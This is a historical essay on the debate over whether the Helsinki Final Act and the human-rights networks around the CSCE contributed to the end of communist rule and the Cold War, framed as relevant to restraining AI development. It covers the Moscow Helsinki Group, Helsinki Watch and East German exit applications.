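# Did the Helsinki process help end the Cold War? The causal debate and its lessons for AI restraint

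## What was the CSCE, and what has to be explained about the end of the Cold War?

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) was a negotiation among 35 states from both sides of the Cold War, together with the review meetings that followed it. Their leaders signed its main product, the Helsinki Final Act, on 1 August 1975. In it they agreed on rules about frontiers, force and non-intervention, and promised to respect human rights. Fourteen years later the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and in 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the CSCE contributed to these changes. The answer matters to anyone who hopes that a standing negotiation between rivals could restrain AI development.

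### Two blocs and a conference

Two alliances divided postwar Europe. NATO tied the United States and Canada to most of Western Europe, and the Warsaw Treaty Organization tied six East European states to the Soviet Union. Each had an economic counterpart, the European Community in the West and Comecon in the East. According to Mutz (2016), in *The CSCE up to the End of the Cold War*, all 15 NATO members, all seven Warsaw Treaty members and 13 neutral and non-aligned states, including the Holy See, joined the CSCE. Albania and Andorra were the only European states that did not join.

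The idea was originally Soviet. In *Towards a Pan-European Security*, Hotta (2026) traces it to February 1954, when the Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed a collective security treaty for the whole continent while his government was trying to stop West Germany from rearming. West Germany joined NATO the following year anyway. In a 1966 declaration, the Warsaw Treaty states called for a European conference and for the dissolution of both alliances, a step no Western government would consider. In their more modest appeal of March 1969, they asked for recognition of the existing territorial and political order and guarantees against changing it by force. Hotta thinks the Soviet side had by then stopped trying to exclude the United States, but Mutz reads the appeal as a sign that its signatories still hoped for a purely European meeting.

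Western governments attached conditions. They insisted that the United States and Canada take part and that separate talks on cutting conventional forces in Central Europe run in parallel, which is one reason the CSCE itself had so little to do with troop numbers. NATO members also wanted progress first on Berlin and on West Germany's treaties with its eastern neighbors, and preparatory talks before any conference opened. Badalassi and Snyder describe in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* how the West Europeans added human rights, cultural exchange, contacts between people and the flow of information to the agenda.

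Preparatory talks began in Helsinki on 22 November 1972. Foreign ministers opened the conference in July 1973, and diplomats then worked on the text in Geneva from September 1973 to July 1975, in 2,341 official sessions by Mutz's count. Any state could block a decision by opposing it, so Malta formally had the same veto as the Soviet Union. Malta used its position to get a section on the Mediterranean into the document.

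The negotiators sorted their subjects into "baskets" to keep them manageable. Andrew Preston recounts in *Heresy from Lesser Voices* that the word came from the Swiss ambassador, who was thinking of a housewife sorting laundry. The first basket covered security: ten principles for relations between states, plus some voluntary measures for giving notice of large military maneuvers. The second covered trade, industry, science and the environment. The third covered family reunification, travel, journalists' working conditions, culture and education. The states also agreed to meet again in Belgrade in 1977 to review what each had done, and left open what would happen after that.

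### What Soviet leaders wanted and what they signed

Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept the frontiers left by the Second World War and the communist governments inside them. They would have preferred a short declaration. They also hoped for Western trade and technology, but the conference brought less of this than they hoped. The Western industrial countries' share of Comecon's foreign trade fell from almost a third in 1975 to under a fifth by 1988. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, held that every state should shape its own society without outside interference. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, told the French president Georges Pompidou that he favored wider contacts, but that the answer would be "a strong 'no'" if anyone raised such issues to shake the Soviet social order (Badalassi and Snyder's translation).

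Hotta treats it as an open question why Soviet leaders pressed so hard for a summit. They already had much of what they wanted, since the two German states had normalized relations in 1972 and the United States had recognized East Germany in 1974. Oil prices were at a record and the Americans had just lost in Vietnam, so the Soviets did not sign out of weakness.

They got less than they had asked for. Under Principle III of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), the states regard one another's frontiers as inviolable and will refrain from "assaulting" them. Under Principle I, they also accept that frontiers can change "by peaceful means and by agreement". Sadigbayli (2022), in *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act*, reconciles the two clauses by arguing that the states sought stable frontiers by ruling out force and one-sided action, which left consent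 as the way to change a border. West Germany needed that option because it did not want to sign away the chance of unification. East German commentators wrote in 1977 that the conference had settled the territorial question permanently and in international law, but Mutz finds neither claim in the text.

Principle VI commits the states to refrain from any intervention, "direct or indirect", in one another's internal affairs. Principle VII commits them to respect human rights and fundamental freedoms, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and confirms the right of individuals to know their rights and act on them. Mutz notes that it differs from the other nine principles because in it governments make a commitment to their own citizens. The two principles left room for dispute over whether one government could complain about another's prisoners without intervening in its internal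 affairs. The forms of interference that Principle VI lists are armed force, coercion and help for terrorists or violent subversion, and a speech at a conference is hard to fit under any of them. But the general ban is broad enough for a Soviet diplomat to have cited it in reply. The CSCE states had agreed to apply all ten principles "equally and unreservedly", so neither side could claim that the principle it preferred ranked higher.

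The commitments in the Final Act were not legally binding. No parliament ratified it, and the signatories declared it ineligible for registration as a treaty with the United Nations. Bond (2025) explains in *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* that participating states call such commitments "politically binding". The signatories did undertake to publish the whole text at home and make it known as widely as possible, and Soviet newspapers printed it. Activists in several communist countries soon began to invoke it.

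Writers still disagree about who got the better of the bargain. Fyodor Lukyanov, in The Moscow Times' *How Russia Can Learn From Helsinki*, argues that the Soviet Union started the process to have its postwar borders confirmed, and succeeded. The historian Michael Cotey Morgan calls the familiar story of borders traded for rights a "myth" and thinks the West prevailed on every significant point. Preston, reviewing Morgan's book, finds that too strong, since Soviet leaders accepted the human-rights language only because they thought nobody could enforce it. Morgan is mostly right about the wording, but the Soviet side did win some points. For example, Western delegates proposed that each state be free to choose, develop and change its political system, and Soviet negotiators kept out the word "change".

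### From 1975 to 1991

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1975 | Leaders of 35 states sign the Final Act |
| 1977–78 | Follow-up meeting in Belgrade ends without substantive results |
| December 1979 | NATO decides to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering talks; Soviet troops invade Afghanistan |
| 1980–83 | Follow-up meeting in Madrid, with a nine-month break; in Poland the Solidarity trade union rises and the government imposes martial law |
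| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| September 1986 | CSCE states agree on the Stockholm Document, with stricter rules on military activities |
| 1986–89 | Follow-up meeting in Vienna ends in January 1989 with detailed human-rights commitments |
| December 1988 | Gorbachev announces large troop cuts at the United Nations |
| 1989 | Communist rule collapses in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania |
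| 1990 | Germany unifies; CSCE leaders sign the Charter of Paris |
| August 1991 | A coup against Gorbachev fails |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves |

The CSCE achieved little in its first ten years. Bond writes that the review meetings were unproductive and that the communist governments began to take their human-rights commitments seriously only after Gorbachev came to power. In October 1991, at a CSCE meeting in Moscow, the participating states declared that human rights were a legitimate concern of all of them and not exclusively an internal affair of each state. Within three months the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. This sequence is equally consistent with a slow effect of the Final Act and with a change in Soviet policy that had other causes and also made the CSCE more effective.

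### Five outcomes under one name

People who explain "the end of the Cold War" often mean different events by it. In the Carnegie Council's *Ambassador Jack Matlock on the 1991 Soviet Coup Attempt* (2011), Matlock, the US ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, dates it to Gorbachev's United Nations speech of 7 December 1988. Snyder (2011) proposes 19 January 1989, the day the Vienna meeting closed, while noting that many people think of the end of communism in Eastern Europe, German reunification and the Soviet collapse. Matlock's date makes the fall of the Berlin Wall a consequence of the Cold War's end, whereas the common view makes it part of what has to be explained. Slides published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2019) describe the end of the Cold War, the Communist Party's loss of control and the Soviet break-up as "connected, but separate". To judge the CSCE's role, it helps to divide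 the events somewhat more finely, into five outcomes.

Soviet retrenchment was the deliberate reduction of foreign commitments and military burdens. It included the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the troop cuts of 1988, and a growing reluctance to prop up allied governments. A small group in Moscow decided on this retrenchment.

The fall of the East European governments in 1989 involved far more people. Polish voters heavily defeated the ruling party in June, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and crowds in Leipzig and Prague protested against governments that could no longer count on Soviet military support.

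The relative lack of violence in these events needs a separate explanation. Soviet troops had crushed unrest in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but they stayed in their barracks there in 1989. Still, more than a thousand people died in Romania, and Soviet forces killed civilians in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius between 1989 and 1991.

The settlement of 1990 was a diplomatic achievement, and no part of it followed automatically from the revolutions of 1989. The two German states and the four wartime powers agreed on unification, Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and both alliances signed a treaty limiting their conventional forces.

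In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states. Nationalism in the republics and the rivalry between Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, did much to cause the breakup, which Gorbachev had tried to prevent.

### Kinds of cause

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but its presence does not guarantee one. A sufficient cause guarantees the outcome, though other causes might also produce it. Cutting the power cable is sufficient to darken a house that has no other source of light. A contributing cause makes an outcome likelier or earlier, or changes its form, but need not be necessary or sufficient. Ice contributes to road accidents, although many cars cross it safely and many accidents happen without it.

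Historians argue mostly about whether a cause was necessary, often without using that word. The political scientist Jack Levy observes, for example, that people commonly say the American Civil War would not have occurred without slavery. *Explaining War and Peace* (Levy and Goertz 2007) collects essays that apply the same test to the end of the Cold War, asking whether it would still have happened without the supposed cause. Nobody can rerun the 1980s, so the answer depends on evidence about what the people involved would otherwise have done.

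Claims about the CSCE's influence vary in strength. Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the human-rights norms of the Final Act contributed directly to the end of communist rule. Snyder argues that the network of activists around it contributed significantly to the end of the Cold War. Preston goes further and finds it hard to imagine Gorbachev's rise without Helsinki. This is close to claiming that Helsinki was necessary, though Gorbachev's rise in 1985 is not one of the five outcomes. Claims about the form the change took are more modest. Suri (2024) holds that some transformation had become unavoidable by the end, but that its exact course depended on leaders' decisions until the last days. If so, a cause could have greatly affected how peacefully communist rule ended while having little effect on whether it ended.

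A cause of one outcome need not be a cause of another. The failed coup of August 1991 hastened the Soviet dissolution but came too late to have caused anything in 1989. Suppose that Soviet retrenchment was necessary for the revolutions of 1989, because Soviet troops would otherwise have put them down. Then whatever was necessary for the retrenchment was also necessary for the revolutions. But something sufficient for the retrenchment may have been far from enough to produce the revolutions, which also required people to march and officials to refrain from shooting them. Matlock similarly argues in the Wilson Center's *The Fifteenth Anniversary of the End of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union could not have ended as it did in 1991 if the Cold War had not ended first. He does not treat the end of the Cold War as a full explanation of the Soviet Union's end, since Gorbachev's reforms and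 the internal pressures they released came in between.

Mutz points out that the CSCE could carry out nothing by itself, because every recommendation needed a decision by national governments, which might have made the same decision without it. He therefore compares the CSCE's results with its goals and does not address causation. Most other writers have been less cautious, and their explanations for the end of the Cold War fall into four groups. The human-rights explanation is that the promises of 1975 gave dissidents and their Western allies a public standard against which to hold communist governments, and the resulting pressure weakened those governments at home and abroad. The economic explanation is that slowing growth and the cost of arms and allies left Soviet leaders unable to sustain the rivalry, so they cut their commitments. A third group of writers emphasizes Gorbachev, who chose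 reform and refused to use force to save allied governments when another Soviet leader might have done otherwise. The fourth explanation is that Western military pressure, above all Ronald Reagan's arms buildup, convinced the Soviet leadership that it could not win an arms race and had to make concessions.

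## How could unenforceable human-rights promises weaken communist governments?

No court or alliance could punish a government for breaking the human-rights promises in the Final Act. In 1975 most observers assumed that if those promises conflicted with the ban on intervention in internal affairs, the ban would take precedence, as LeBlanc (2002) recalls in a review of *The Helsinki Effect*. Earlier experience supported that assumption. Thomas (2014), in *Transnational dynamics of human rights violation and protection*, concedes that neither the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 nor the United Nations covenants of the 1960s significantly changed how states behaved at home. Part of the reason is that human-rights agreements lack an incentive to comply that exists in trade and arms control agreements, where a partner who feels cheated can stop complying too. A government that jails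 its own critics does no direct harm to other governments, so they have little reason to respond, and many want to avoid questions about their own prisons.

Thomas nevertheless thinks that the promises of 1975 had a large effect. He assumes that governments want other governments to accept them, and that this acceptance depends partly on what they say and do about human rights. He also assumes that governments find it increasingly hard to hide their record or to stop people from organizing across borders.

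### Six steps from signature to pressure

The argument then runs through six steps, each of which needs something in order to work.

1. A government signs because it wants the standing that comes with signing. It has to care about that standing, and it has to expect the human-rights clauses to cost little, or at least to cost little soon.
2. The government publishes the text at home. It will do so only if it is proud of the rest of the document or feels bound by a promise to publish.
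3. Citizens cite the text against their own officials. Some of them must be willing to go to prison for this, and the wording must be specific enough to set beside a particular arrest or a refused exit visa.
4. News of repression reaches other countries. Activists need someone to carry it out, and readers abroad must be able to trust what arrives.
5. Western governments raise the cases at follow-up meetings. The meetings have to exist, and politicians must have more to gain at home from speaking up than they lose by annoying Moscow.
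6. The accused government must make concessions or lose standing. This works only if its leaders value the standing more than the control they would give up.

The last step looks like the weakest, because a government can keep arresting people and put up with the criticism. Thomas's chapter *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe* (1999) suggests how the promises could matter even then. The Final Act encouraged independent groups to form and gave sympathizers in the West a justification for working with them. These groups then challenged governments that had long monopolized public life. On this account, a government could refuse every concession and still face a better organized society. Thomas does not treat this as the only cause of 1989, and he adds that the effect varied in depth and duration between countries.

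He wrote the chapter for a book in which the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink proposed a "spiral model" of human-rights change. In the model, activists in a repressive state appeal to allies abroad, and the state denies the charges. As pressure grows, it makes tactical concessions, such as treating a famous prisoner more leniently. Officials who keep repeating that the norms are valid then find it hard to back away from them, ministries begin to adapt, and systematic violations eventually end. In all seven of the book's cases where the government accepted the norms, lasting improvement followed. But seven is a small number, and a government that had decided to reform for other reasons would probably also begin by accepting the norms.

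### The Moscow Helsinki Group

Brezhnev's government had good reason to print the Final Act because it regarded the agreement as one of its major achievements. The National Security Archive (2006), a Washington research institute that has published KGB and party papers on Soviet dissent, concludes that Brezhnev was deeply committed to the CSCE but did not see what its humanitarian provisions might lead to. He believed he had an understanding with the US administration about borders and non-interference. By contrast, Soviet publishers did not print the Universal Declaration, and police confiscated copies when they searched apartments, as Dmitri Makarov, then a co-chair of the Moscow group, explained in the U.S. Helsinki Commission's 2021 podcast *Agents of the Future*.

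Publication alone did not produce activists. Many dissidents thought the Final Act was a giveaway to the Soviet state. The physicist Yuri Orlov asked Lyudmila Alexeyeva, a historian and fellow dissident, whether she had read it, and then had to work hard to persuade her that it was of any use. Orlov announced the group's formation on 12 May 1976 in the apartment of Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident. Sakharov never joined, although his wife, Yelena Bonner, did. The eleven founders chose an official name that described the group as a public group to assist in carrying out the Final Act at home. The word "assist" put some dissidents off, but it also meant that the authorities would have to prosecute people for offering to help them keep a promise.

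The members collected complaints from across the country, traveling to remote regions and receiving visitors at home. They checked what they could, removed emotional language and typed up the facts. They sent 35 copies of each document by registered mail to Brezhnev and the Moscow embassies of the other 34 signatories, and passed copies to foreign journalists and diplomats. By September 1982 the group had produced 195 numbered documents on subjects including religious persecution, the treatment of national minorities and the abuse of psychiatry. Sarah Snyder, who joined Makarov on the podcast, thinks the group's reputation for accuracy explains much of its influence, because Western broadcasters and politicians could repeat its reports without much fear of embarrassment.

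The KGB was worried about the Final Act before the Moscow Helsinki Group existed. In December 1975 its chief, Yuri Andropov, told the Politburo that the country had 860 political prisoners, and that between 1971 and 1974 his officers had given 63,108 people "prophylactic treatment", which usually meant a summons and a warning. He put the number of "hostile elements" in the hundreds of thousands. According to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), Andropov concluded that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents despite the attention from abroad. He had reason to exaggerate the threat, however. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Central Committee official who later advised Gorbachev, wrote in his diary that the report was meant to justify this policy, and the head of a secret police force has an interest in making its targets sound dangerous.

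Even so, the KGB made unusually few arrests of human-rights activists in 1975 and 1976. The National Security Archive attributes this to concern for détente and for the position of the West European Communist parties, some of which had begun to criticize Soviet repression. This is probably the best evidence for the sixth step in Thomas's argument, since Soviet leaders put up with activity they disliked to protect their standing. But their patience lasted only about a year and a half. By 1977 détente was bringing them less and the groups looked more threatening. A KGB memorandum of 5 January 1977, listed in the Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups*, proposed measures against the Moscow group and its counterparts in Ukraine and Lithuania. Two weeks later the party's Secretariat resolved to stop the activities of Orlov and three others.

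In May 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in labor camps and five in internal exile for anti-Soviet agitation. That July another founder, Anatoly Shcharansky, received thirteen years in prison and camps. Most of the others went to the camps, into internal exile or abroad. The few members still free dissolved the group in September 1982.

The arrests also put the group on the diplomatic agenda. Jimmy Carter, who became US president in January 1977, made human rights a main subject of his dealings with Moscow, and by February the Politburo was instructing its ambassador in Washington on what to tell the secretary of state about the subject. In 1986 Reagan's national security adviser received a memorandum on Orlov's case, and the Soviet government sent Orlov to the United States as part of a bargain that settled a spy scandal and cleared the way for the Reykjavik summit. In 1990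 the Supreme Court of the Russian republic annulled his conviction, finding that he had criticized officials for not complying with specific points of international human-rights agreements and that this was not a crime. The group had made the same argument, but a Soviet court could safely accept it only after Gorbachev's reforms.

### Charter 77 and the Polish committees

Activists in Ukraine and Lithuania founded Helsinki groups in November 1976, and Georgians and Armenians followed within months. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 appeared in January 1977 as a declaration with a growing circle of supporters but no fixed organization. Its supporters drew attention to the contradictions between Czechoslovak law, the government's signature on the Final Act and everyday life. They included liberals, anarchists, Catholics and reform communists, who were unlikely to agree on a political program but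 could all ask the state to keep its promises. They won attention abroad, and several went to prison. Ivan Havel, whose brother Václav was one of the imprisoned spokesmen, told an American visitor in 1981 that publicity was important but that economic pressure might influence the government more at that point.

Poland fits the argument less well. The intellectuals who founded the Workers' Defense Committee (KOR) in 1976 wanted to bring workers into the opposition. According to research by Anna Delius, which Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark summarize in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, the founders tended to avoid the language of human rights with workers and talked about everyday workplace problems instead. KOR also grew out of contacts that predated the Final Act. After the government crushed student protests in 1968, left-wing Catholics offered help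 to disillusioned reform communists, and the two groups found common ground in the idea of human dignity.

A Polish committee devoted to Helsinki monitoring came later. Soviet activists had sought allies abroad, but in Poland a foreign ally helped start the local group. Jeri Laber, the American director of a new New York organization called Helsinki Watch, suggested the committee to KOR members in Warsaw in September 1979, and by her account they began organizing at once. By 1981 the Polish Helsinki Committee was reporting on the repression of union leaders.

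### Snyder and the network in the West

The Final Act allowed Western politicians to raise human rights, but that alone did not make them do so. President Gerald Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, valued the document as a contribution to détente and expected little else from it. American policy had to change before the fifth step in Thomas's argument could work, and Snyder's research is largely about the people who changed it. In *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, Snyder (2011) argues that a transnational network of activists made human rights a central element of East-West diplomacy and influenced governments on both sides. Thomas puts more weight on the norms themselves and on how they changed what states wanted. The two accounts are compatible, but Snyder's depends more on particular people being in a position to influence policy.

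One of those people was Millicent Fenwick, a Republican member of Congress from New Jersey. On a visit to the Soviet Union in 1975 she met Orlov, who told her that dissidents needed pressure from the West as well as their own monitoring. She went home and introduced a bill to create the US Helsinki Commission, which was established in June 1976 with six senators, six representatives and officials from the State, Defense and Commerce departments. The State Department and the White House disliked having legislators involved in foreign policy. Snyder traces the idea for the Commission to the 1975 trip, while the National Security Archive credits an appeal by the Moscow group in June 1976 with persuading Fenwick to act. Snyder's version seems more likely, because the Commission was in place within a month of the group's founding. In either version, Orlov helped start both the group and the Commission.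 The Commission's staff translated the Moscow group's documents and circulated them to other governments.

The follow-up meeting in Belgrade in 1977–78 gave the Carter administration its first chance to side openly with the dissidents in front of the other signatories. Private organizations played a small part there; they were few and had little money or political influence. Arthur Goldberg, who led the US delegation, left convinced that the United States needed a private monitoring committee like the one in Moscow, and he helped secure $400,000 from the Ford Foundation for its first two years. The committee, Helsinki Watch, was at work by early 1979 under Robert Bernstein, the president of the publisher Random House. Its founders expected it to finish its reports in time for the next meeting, in Madrid in 1980.

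Snyder (2009), in *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War*, describes how Helsinki Watch turned the Moscow group's material into detailed reports that featured individual dissidents. One cover paired a photograph of Orlov smiling in 1977, before his arrest, with one of him looking worn out in exile seven years later. In July 1979 the organization telephoned Bonner in Moscow during a public ceremony in New York, but someone cut the line after a few sentences. Aryeh Neier, the vice chair, wanted Americans to know the names of Orlov, Václav Havel and the Polish activist Adam Michnik because he thought people rally to a cause when they can identify with individuals.

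Diplomats had long disagreed about whether to use those names. Under "quiet diplomacy", a Western official would ask privately for a prisoner's release, so that the other side could agree without appearing to give in. "Naming names" meant raising the case in front of all the other delegations. Helsinki Watch campaigned for naming names before the Madrid meeting, with an article in *The New York Times* in which Laber warned against State Department caution. During the meeting it held press conferences, gave delegations its own research and kept a permanent office in the city, even after most of the estimated 1,500 journalists who came for the opening week had gone home. Max Kampelman, the US ambassador to the meeting, arranged a lunch at which Laber told 14 ambassadors from NATO and neutral countries what she had seen on a 25-day trip through Eastern Europe. She had the impression that many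 of them were thinking about individual victims for the first time.

The Madrid meeting ran until 1983, and its length helped the activists because a complaint that a Moscow prosecutor had ignored could come up in session after session. But Kampelman noticed that West European delegates faced no public pressure at home to press such complaints, and Neier worried that Soviet officials would dismiss Helsinki Watch as a tool of the Reagan administration. In September 1982 Laber brought together people from 18 countries at Lake Como in Italy, and they agreed to found the International Helsinki Federation, based in Vienna. It began with eight national committees, from Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. The neutral members mattered because their governments often brokered compromises at CSCE meetings. In the federation's early days, some committees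 consisted of one concerned person.

The network also had less local presence than an account of its meetings might suggest. Many letters from Helsinki Watch never arrived, and people in Czechoslovakia learned of it mainly through Voice of America broadcasts. One Czech dissident told Laber in 1981 that he had assumed the organization was dormant. When Hungarians wanted to form a Helsinki group in 1983, she discouraged them because she feared for their safety.

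### What the interviews and archives can show

Thomas interviewed dozens of officials and activists from the United States, Western Europe, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union, and compared their accounts with government papers and the dissidents' own texts. Snyder used Helsinki Watch's internal files, the papers of members of Congress, a smaller number of Soviet documents, and interviews with Neier, Laber, Shcharansky and others. These sources are very good for tracing how a report got from a Moscow apartment to a conference table, and who persuaded whom. They leave little doubt that activists changed what Western governments said at CSCE meetings.

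It is much less informative about how communist leaders reacted, partly because most of the Soviet files on the persecution of dissidents remain closed. Much of the evidence of influence also comes from people with a stake in the answer. Helsinki Watch's own Madrid office called the organization "a force to be reckoned with" in an internal report. Václav Havel, thanking his hosts at Helsinki Watch in February 1990, said that without their help the Czechoslovak revolution would "perhaps" not have happened. Pleas from people who needed help are more convincing. In 1985 a Yugoslav dissident asked Neier to help a man facing trial, and wrote that Neier's earlier efforts had saved others from very long sentences. Yugoslavia, however, was outside the Soviet bloc and on better terms with the West. Snyder acknowledges that Helsinki Watch gained influence over Western and neutral policymakers but remained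 frustrated in the East, and that for years its efforts to free imprisoned monitors largely failed.

Arie Bloed, who helped set up the Netherlands Helsinki Committee in the 1980s, reviewed Snyder's book warmly but complained that she concentrates on Helsinki Watch and neglects the West European committees, such as the Norwegian one, which had over 2,000 members. He also thinks she slightly overestimates the activists' effect on Soviet policy under Gorbachev, when officials in Moscow courted Western human-rights organizations for their own reasons. Bloed belonged to the movement, so he had no motive to play down its importance.

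Richardson-Little and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that Thomas's account makes human rights look like a Western idea that entered the East through the Final Act, and that later work, including Snyder's, still favors the perspective of Western diplomats and activists. Soviet dissidents were already invoking human rights in the late 1960s. East European governments had their own theory of socialist human rights and had ratified the United Nations covenants by 1975, before Britain, France or the United States. Citizens learned to use these promises against the state. In Bulgaria, for instance, the party had told workers since the 1960s that higher productivity would bring them more social rights. When it did not, some of them protested in the name of those rights.

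If this is right, the idea that citizens could hold a communist government to its word did not originate with the Final Act. But the Act added several things that the earlier texts lacked: the Soviet press had printed it, 34 other governments had signed it and could receive complaints, and the signatories had agreed to meet and review what each had done. The case for a distinct CSCE contribution therefore rests mainly on publication and the follow-up meetings, and less on the wording of Principle VII.

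By 2014 Thomas had become more cautious, accepting research showing that the most repressive states do not become less repressive after they ratify human-rights treaties. The studies he cites find that foreign pressure works best on new or partial democracies, on centralized states whose leaders control their own officials, and on states that are vulnerable to sanctions or disapproval. The Soviet Union of the 1970s was centralized, but it was also a stable autocracy, which made success less likely by these criteria. Thomas also criticized earlier work, including his own, for treating repressive governments as passive targets. They can respond by publicizing abuses in the countries that criticize them, as Soviet officials often did, or by passing laws that cut local activists off from foreign money and contacts.

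## Did human-rights activism matter where communist rule fell?

By 1982 the security services had defeated organized dissent in most of the Soviet bloc. The Moscow Helsinki Group had dissolved itself, Poland was under martial law and Václav Havel was in prison. Snyder's *Helsinki Watch, the IHF, and the Transnational Campaign for Human Rights* (2011) describes how repression of the monitoring groups had worsened since the Belgrade meeting. According to *Defining the Ideological 'Enemy'*, a study of KGB reports, the KGB saw détente and the CSCE as the main threat from 1975 to 1980, but from 1981 to 1985 it was more concerned with Reagan's anti-communist "crusade" and arms buildup.

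Communist rule in Eastern Europe lasted another seven years. If activists inside the bloc weakened it, communist rule should have been more secure in 1985, after the police had removed most of them, than in 1977. Anyone who accepts the human-rights explanation therefore has to identify what kept up the pressure after they were gone.

### What held the police back

The historian Douglas Selvage accepts that the KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, crushed the human-rights groups. But he argues from the files of the Warsaw Pact security services that they could not suppress the Western half of the network, which kept lobbying, and that Warsaw Pact governments needed Western economic help and arms control agreements too much to ignore it. Selvage calls this "transformation by linkage", as Pap (2025) reports in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics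 of the Helsinki Process*, using the diplomatic term for making progress on one subject depend on progress on another.

In a chapter of Peter and Wentker's *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt* (2012), Selvage describes one such bargain at the Madrid meeting. Soviet leaders wanted the meeting to call a European disarmament conference, mainly because they hoped it would help turn West European opinion against NATO's new missiles. They also wanted to keep trading with Western Europe while the United States imposed sanctions over Afghanistan. In return, they offered easier family reunification and better conditions for foreign journalists, and in 1983 they accepted further meetings of experts on human rights and human contacts.

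The bargain also came to include individual prisoners and would-be emigrants. Ambassador Kampelman negotiated in secret with Sergei Kondrashev, a KGB officer in the Soviet delegation. By the end of June 1983, more than 60 members of two Pentecostal families had left the Soviet Union, including several who had lived for years in the US embassy in Moscow. Kondrashev also indicated that Moscow would free Shcharansky if he requested release on grounds of poor health. Shcharansky considered his arrest illegal, so he refused to sign the request and stayed in prison.

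Selvage does not think Soviet leaders intended to allow more freedom at home, any more than they had in 1975. The missiles arrived anyway, so the Soviets had made concessions on paper without getting what they wanted in return. Their allies bore most of the burden, because they depended more on Western trade and had to live with the new promises. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, complained to a visiting KGB deputy chairman in September 1983 that Moscow was 1,600 kilometers from Berlin and that "from a distance of 1 km, the situation looks somewhat different."

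A skeptic could accept all of this and still attribute the results to Western money. Western governments could have offered credit and trade without the Final Act. West Germany had been paying East Germany to release political prisoners since the early 1960s, and Anja Mihr, another contributor to the volume, puts the later average at about 1,300 releases a year. She also finds that most of the East German prisoners whom Amnesty International knew about were released early. Amnesty could never prove that its letters were the reason, and the West German payments are an obvious alternative explanation.

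Still, money does not explain what Western governments asked for in return. A lender could have demanded higher interest or better access for its exporters. The CSCE texts supplied a list of other demands that 35 governments had already accepted in principle. The texts also gave ordinary citizens grounds for making demands of their own, which no loan could have done. East German records are good enough to trace this effect over fourteen years.

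### Exit applications in East Germany

In the Final Act, governments had promised to treat requests for family reunification "in a positive and humanitarian spirit". East Germans who wanted to leave took this as an invitation to apply. Anja Hanisch (in Peter and Wentker) reports that the Stasi counted about 12,500 exit applications in 1975 and almost 20,000 the year after. Officially, exit applications did not exist and there was no form for them. People who wrote their own often lost their positions at work or saw their children barred from the university entrance exam. They applied alone or with their families, but Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's website, describes them as a movement from the mid-1970s because they tried to find one another and attract public attention.

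East German leaders understood the danger early. From 1979 their foreign minister, Oskar Fischer, warned his Warsaw Pact colleagues against making humanitarian concessions in exchange for a disarmament conference, and in 1981 he told the party leader, Erich Honecker, that applications to leave the country would rise sharply. By one former diplomat's account, Honecker decided in 1983 to reject the Madrid document and gave way only after Andrei Gromyko pressed him hard. Under its terms, states were to decide applications as quickly as possible, and applicants were not to suffer for applying and could reapply if refused. The party newspaper at first printed the document only in its Berlin edition.

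Fischer was right. First-time applications rose to about 3,900 between July and September 1983, some 1,400 more than in the previous quarter, and to about 5,200 in the last three months of the year. By then there were 30,000 applicants, the most ever. The government issued a decree on family reunification to appear compliant, but secretly ordered officials to keep rejecting nearly everyone. Some applicants replied that the decree contradicted "the documents of Helsinki and Madrid". This is the most convincing evidence that the CSCE texts affected ordinary people, because the officials who recorded it had no wish to exaggerate the CSCE's influence. But a meeting did not always bring more applications. The number fell in 1977 and 1978, around the time of the Belgrade meeting, mainly because the government had expelled several thousand people.

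In 1984, after Madrid, the government approved several thousand applications to leave in the hope of calming the situation, according to Hanisch. *Deutsch-deutsche Übersiedlungsstatistik 1961–1990*, from German History in Documents and Images, shows that the number of people moving from East to West Germany rose from 11,343 in 1983 to 40,974 in 1984, then fell to 24,912 in 1985. The party had not prepared its members for this. In *Emigration Causes Uneasiness in the Party*, a Leipzig report dated 14 March 1984 from the same collection, members complained that they could not argue convincingly because nobody had told them anything. At one vocational school, a civics teacher told an apprentice that 100 people had been leaving every day since January and that it was good to be rid of such citizens.

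Some of these members asked whether there was an agreement with West Germany. The question was sensible, because West German banks had lent East Germany a billion marks with a government guarantee in the summer of 1983, and Honecker had good reason to keep his creditors friendly. The approvals of 1984 probably had two causes, a backlog of applicants whom the Madrid document had encouraged and a lender who cared about them. There would have been fewer people to release without the backlog, and the government could more easily have kept refusing them if the lender had not cared. Emigration also removed many of the most determined critics, which is one reason East Germany's organized opposition stayed small. But it did not satisfy those who remained, and by the end of September 1989 the number of applications had reached 160,785.

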